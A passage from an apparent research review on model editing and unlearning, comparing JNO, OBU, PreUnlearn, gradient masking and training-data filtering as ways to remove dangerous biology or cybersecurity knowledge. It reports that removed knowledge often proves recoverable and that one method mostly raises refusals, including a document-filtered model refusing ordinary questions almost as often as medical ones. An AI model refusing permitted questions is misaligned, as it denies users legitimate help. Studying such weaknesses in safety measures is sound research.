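With $d_i = 0.6$, the value can move 80% as far as it otherwise could, and with $d_i = 0.95$, 31% as far. If the keys point the same way, it can't move at all. Propagation and preservation therefore conflict wherever a fact that should change has nearly the same key as one that should not.

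JNO chooses the values $v_i$ by minimising

$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^{*} \mid v_i) + \alpha\sum_i (1 + d_i)\lVert v_i - Wk_i\rVert^2 + \beta\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\lVert v_i - v_j\rVert^2$$

The first term makes each value produce its new answer $o_i^{*}$. The second keeps the value close to the old one, especially near preserved facts. Many different values can produce the same answer, and JNO favors those that need less change, which resembles choosing a nearby replacement in an image model. The third term coordinates values whose keys are similar. If the chosen values don't produce the right answers, the program rejects the edit. Otherwise, it writes the values into the model with AlphaEdit's projection.

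Huang and colleagues made 839 edits about popular subjects from RippleEdits, in batches of ten. These are the percentages for Llama 3:

| Method | The edit itself | Logical generalisation | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3 | 53.8 | 36.1 |
| MEMIT | 95.2 | 58.3 | 43.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 55.7 |
| JNO, no refusals | 98.9 | 66.4 | 66.5 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 72.4 |

JNO refused 3.7% of the edits, which count as failures in the table. Refusing them raised propagation and preservation by about six points each, more than those edits could account for directly. The edits accumulate in the same model, so a bad one can probably spoil the results of others.

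The conflict between propagation and preservation is less visible in these results than in the theory. Removing the second term lowered relation specificity from 72.4% to 56.1%, and logical generalisation also fell slightly. Removing the third lowered logical generalisation from 72.1% to 61.2% and relation specificity by four points. If restraint had been limiting propagation, removing the second term should have improved it. Perhaps the values chosen without restraint also disturbed the other new facts.

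The propagation scores also measure something different from those of Cohen and colleagues, who edited one fact and tested whether its consequences followed. Here the program generates a list of consequences, and every method in the table edits them along with the original fact. JNO is therefore better at writing a group of related facts into a model, but this doesn't mean the model has learned to infer them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a finite list can't guarantee correct answers about facts outside it, and suggest testing this by withholding some consequences from the edit.

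## What this means for removing dangerous knowledge

A developer may want a language model that can help with vaccine research but not with biological weapons. The evidence on ripple effects suggests an argument that no edit to a finished model can achieve this cleanly:

1. Inside the model, dangerous knowledge shares structure with harmless knowledge.
2. Edits spread along shared structure.
3. Removing dangerous knowledge after training must therefore harm the harmless knowledge around it or leave some of the dangerous knowledge behind.

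The steps are plausible, but most of the evidence for them comes from harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as horses, capital cities and all of biology.

### How much dangerous and harmless knowledge share

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) points out that attack and defence in cybersecurity share vocabulary, syntax and reasoning, so a model that learns by predicting text will tend to represent them alike. This overlap is expected rather than measured. Ronchetti describes paired harmful and harmless questions as close neighbours based on their wording, without measuring the distance between their activations.

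The best evidence about dangerous biology itself is indirect. Rinberg and colleagues found that damage was greatest close to the target, as we would expect if related concepts share structure, but they didn't measure whether they do.

Whether an edit can remove dangerous knowledge and leave useful knowledge intact probably also depends on what counts as dangerous. If vaccine makers and weapon makers need the same laboratory technique, an edit can't remove it for one and keep it for the other. An edit could in principle remove a detail that has no peaceful use, even if the model stores it near harmless facts.

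### Whether removal must do harm

The strongest evidence that shared structure causes damage comes from an experiment by Wybitul and colleagues, who varied how separate biology was from other subjects. Their models were small, and the target was all of biology. A narrower target would leave less to remove, but the knowledge around it would be more closely related. Medicine, chemistry and environmental science were already the hardest subjects to protect in their experiment, partly because they were missing from the texts used to preserve other knowledge during unlearning.

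The theorem that Wang and colleagues proposed for image models doesn't show that this tendency is unavoidable, because its proof needs an extra assumption. They also didn't test the theorem on harmful content.

The word "must" in the third step is therefore too strong. Current methods usually harm neighbouring knowledge or leave some of the target knowledge behind, and knowledge that seemed to be gone has often proved recoverable. But Wybitul and colleagues found that the size of the trade-off depends on how entangled the model is. The argument is strongest against removing knowledge from a model whose developer did nothing during training to keep that knowledge separate.

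### Rebuilding a capability from harmless pieces

Even a clean removal might not be enough. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from a capability, which draws on many pieces of knowledge. They argue that a model could rebuild a lost capability from pieces that are harmless on their own. For example, a model that no longer knew how to attack software might work it out again from basic programming concepts, and removing those concepts too would make the model useless to programmers.

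This objection applies even without entanglement. Suppose a dangerous conclusion $C$ follows from two harmless facts, $A$ and $B$, and the model stores all three in separate weights. An edit could remove $C$ without disturbing $A$ or $B$, but the model could still infer $C$ from them. To prevent this, the editor would have to remove $A$ or $B$ as well, along with everything useful that depends on it.

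Barez and colleagues argue from examples and don't report an experiment. How much their point matters depends on how much dangerous expertise a model can deduce. Experiments on fact editing give some reason for concern. Models combined facts far better when they reasoned step by step than when they answered immediately, so better reasoning should make it easier for them to rebuild removed knowledge.

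Much scientific knowledge consists of experimental results that nobody could deduce from general principles. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models on text after filtering out documents related to biological threats. The training text still included a large part of the web, with plenty of other science, but the models scored no better than chance on one test of the missing knowledge, so they evidently hadn't rebuilt it. However, these models had 6.9 billion parameters and no training as assistants, and the test covered facts, not plans, so the result is weak evidence about models that reason well.

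Barez and colleagues also warn that removing knowledge can create blind spots. A model without knowledge of security vulnerabilities may fail to detect one in the code it is writing. In that case, the knowledge a developer wants to remove also helps make the model safe to use.

### Separating harmful from harmless within a subject

Ronchetti's method, Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning (OBU), protects the harmless knowledge most at risk. It uses the same kind of projection as AlphaEdit, but it protects harmless questions matched to the harmful ones, whereas AlphaEdit protects a random sample of Wikipedia facts. For example, OBU pairs a question about verifying a security patch with one about exploiting the flaw.

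The program runs 2,076 of these harmless questions through the model, records the activations that enter a weight matrix, and protects the smallest set of directions that accounts for 95% of their variation.

One version of OBU trains an update to make the model worse at predicting 800 passages about cyberattacks. The other calculates an update directly from the model's activations on those passages.

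In the layers that Ronchetti edited, the protected directions took up only 8% of the dimensions on average, leaving 92% for the edit to change. But if most of the dangerous knowledge lies in the protected 8%, an edit confined to the other dimensions can't remove it.

Ronchetti tested OBU on four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The table gives the trained version's results as percentages of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. The first column of scores covers the cybersecurity part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, where scores should fall. The second covers a general exam, where they should stay the same. Random guessing would score 25% on both.

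| Model | Cybersecurity questions, before → after | General exam, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| SmolLM3 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |
| Granite 4.2 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |

Three of the models kept nearly all the knowledge the edit was meant to remove. Granite lost a lot of it, but the removal was hardly selective. After correcting for guessing, its score fell by about 77% on the cybersecurity questions and 73% on the general ones. The other version of OBU showed a similar pattern on Gemma when Ronchetti protected fewer directions.

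In some models, the edits increased refusals more than they removed knowledge. Qwen3.5 answered 22.5% of the harmful questions in a separate test before the edit and 3.9% after it. SmolLM3 almost never refused before or after the edit. Ronchetti concludes that OBU mainly steers a model towards refusals it already tended to give. He edited only attention matrices in the last quarter of the layers, so changing other parts of the network might remove more knowledge.

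The damage to related knowledge is unclear because the test of harmless questions counts any answer as a success, even a wrong one. After the edit, Granite answered 99.8% of these questions, but its general exam score fell by 20 points.

### Estimating the damage beforehand

A developer would like to know where an edit might do damage before running it. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) try to predict this from the texts alone. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew 100 sets of 50 passages. They then used three unlearning methods to make two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, forget each set separately.

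The measure of damage was perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. The harshest method, gradient ascent, raises the loss on the target passages. In Llama 3.1, it multiplied perplexity by 5.2 on those passages, by 3.8 on other passages about the same topic and by 2.4 on other topics. The two gentler methods did much less damage, but it was also greatest on the target passages and smallest on other topics.

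The effect was less dramatic in a multiple-choice test of the Llama models. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the target, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics. The damage still declined with distance from the target, but it was only slightly greater on the same topic than on other topics.

To predict the damage, Su and colleagues compare the change on an evaluation set $e$ with the change on the forget set $f$:

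$$\rho = \frac{\log(\text{perplexity on } e \text{ after} \,/\, \text{before})}{\log(\text{perplexity on } f \text{ after} \,/\, \text{before})}$$

A $\rho$ of 0 means that performance on the evaluation set did not drop, and 1 means that it dropped as much as performance on the target. The average figures for Llama 3.1 give a $\rho$ of about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics.

The predictor uses 80 features of the two sets of text, such as their length, their variety and the distance between their average embeddings. It doesn't need the model's gradients or an edited copy of the model. Distance was the most informative single feature, and edits did less damage when the two sets were farther apart.

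On topics the predictor hadn't seen in training, the rank correlation between predicted and actual damage was as high as 0.93 for gradient ascent. It was 0.86 to 0.90 for one of the two gentler methods and at least 0.51 for the other. But another analysis in the paper, supposedly following the same procedure, gives only 0.54 to 0.59 for Llama across the three methods. The predictor is clearly better than chance, but its accuracy is uncertain.

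Making the prediction leaves the model unchanged, so it neither harms nearby subjects nor reduces the damage that removal does to them. A developer could use it to choose between forget sets or to decide which neighbouring texts to add to the retain set. It may be least helpful for dangerous knowledge. Su and colleagues used well-separated topics, whereas harmful and harmless texts about the same virus could have almost the same embedding. The predictor would then probably indicate a high risk of damage without showing how to avoid it.

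### Confining a subject to removable parameters

Another response is to prepare for the removal during training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed Selective Gradient Masking for this purpose in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They reserved some parameters for biology, then set them to zero after training to remove that knowledge. Wybitul and colleagues later used the method to vary entanglement.

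The experiment used a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia and compared the method with two ways of filtering the training text. The weak filter removes biology articles, and the strict filter also removes articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Both filtered models trained for the same number of steps as a model trained on unfiltered text, so they saw more text on other subjects.

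Because differences in loss are hard to interpret, Shilov and colleagues convert them into differences in computation. They train ordinary models of four sizes and fit a curve, $\ell = \alpha C^{-\beta}$, that relates the loss $\ell$ to the amount of computation $C$. If a model trained with computation $C$ has a loss that an ordinary model could have reached with $C'$, its penalty is $1 - C'/C$. A good method produces a high penalty on biology without damaging the model's performance elsewhere.

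| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Gradient masking removed the most biology, but it considerably worsened the model's performance on neighbouring subjects. An ordinary model could have done as well on them with 38% less computation. Some of this loss is hard to avoid, because articles about medicine contain biology and a model without biology will predict them less well. The weak filter did much less harm to these subjects but left slightly more biology in the model, probably because the model learned some from the articles the filter kept.

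The main advantage of gradient masking is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to be removed, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. Although the model was trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish, after the removal it predicted Spanish only about as well as an ordinary model trained on fewer than 1 million. The reserved parameters already handled Spanish, so they absorbed most of what the model learned from the unlabelled text.

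A developer could also keep the model as it was before the removal and offer it to trusted users, such as medical researchers. In the standard setup, this model was already bad at biology, with a penalty of 85%. Looser masking reduced that penalty to 30% and still gave a penalty of 88% after the removal.

These models are too small for a meaningful test of dangerous capabilities, so all the results are losses on ordinary text. Biology is also easier to separate from other subjects than the dangerous part of virology is from the rest of the field. A narrower target would be more closely related to the knowledge around it, and the reserved parameters might absorb more of that knowledge. The developer must also decide before training starts what to remove.

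### Leaving the text out of training

Filtering the training data avoids the need for an edit, because the model never learns the dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used a list of 6,178 technical terms to find documents that might relate to biological threats. Their strong filter discarded every document with at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. Their weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it passed the suspect documents to a classifier, which discarded about half of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

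Researchers tested models trained on data from which dangerous biology knowledge had been filtered out. They used the biology questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, excluding those that other models could answer from the options alone. Filtering lowered accuracy from 43% to about 34%, where chance is 25%. When the filtered models had to rate each answer separately instead of comparing the options, they did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology, and they found that knowledge filtered out of the training data was much harder to restore than knowledge removed after training.

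The loss of harmless biology is more of a concern. The term list includes terms as general as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells", and in one test only 44% of the documents it caught belonged to the target. If the proportion was similar in the training text, the strong filter discarded more harmless documents than relevant ones. Filtering prevents an edit from spreading through the weights, but the documents still mix harmful and harmless knowledge.

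In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) reduce this problem by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. They try to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. A classifier marks the medical tokens in each document, and the model trains on the document without learning to predict those tokens. In a stricter version, a placeholder replaces each marked token.

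With the stricter version of token filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering lowered scores on two medical exams to around chance. It slightly lowered biology scores and had no visible effect on other subjects. In a comparison using smaller models, token filtering harmed biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge.

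These are the best results for a neighbouring subject among the approaches described here, although medicine is only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering also had a greater effect on larger models, in tests of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model needs to know a subject to refuse questions about it, a concern related to the blind spots that Barez and colleagues describe. They trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model from the stricter version refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered the ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

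Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered models learned to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. The models could recognise medical text in general but had difficulty distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A model may therefore be able to refuse all questions on a subject it knows little about, but be unable to judge which of those questions are dangerous.

Filtering can't help with a model that already exists, and it doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. A company that runs its own model could use this property to give trusted researchers access to dangerous knowledge, by letting them connect the model to a specialist database that other users can't reach.

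### What developers do

By 2025, leading developers were treating help with biological and chemical weapons as a practical risk. O'Brien and colleagues quote several of the developers' documents. Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific background make such weapons. As a precaution, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind warned that a successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach the company's critical level within months.

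A developer that keeps its weights private can leave dangerous knowledge in the model and control access to it by using classifiers to check users' requests and the model's answers. This does no damage to neighbouring knowledge. The developer can't enforce these checks once anyone can download the weights, so removing knowledge and filtering training data matter most for open models.

Some developers also filter their training text. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several had mentioned doing so, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they tested the result. In early 2026, Rathi and Radford wrote that most leading developers used basic filtering, citing documents from 2024 and 2025. Anthropic researchers co-wrote both the gradient-masking and the token-filtering papers, but experiments on small models don't show that the company uses either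 method in its products.

Without those details, outsiders can't tell how much ordinary biology and chemistry the filters remove along with the dangerous material. Developers could show this by publishing how otherwise identical models, trained with and without the filters, score on closely related subjects such as immunology and vaccine research.
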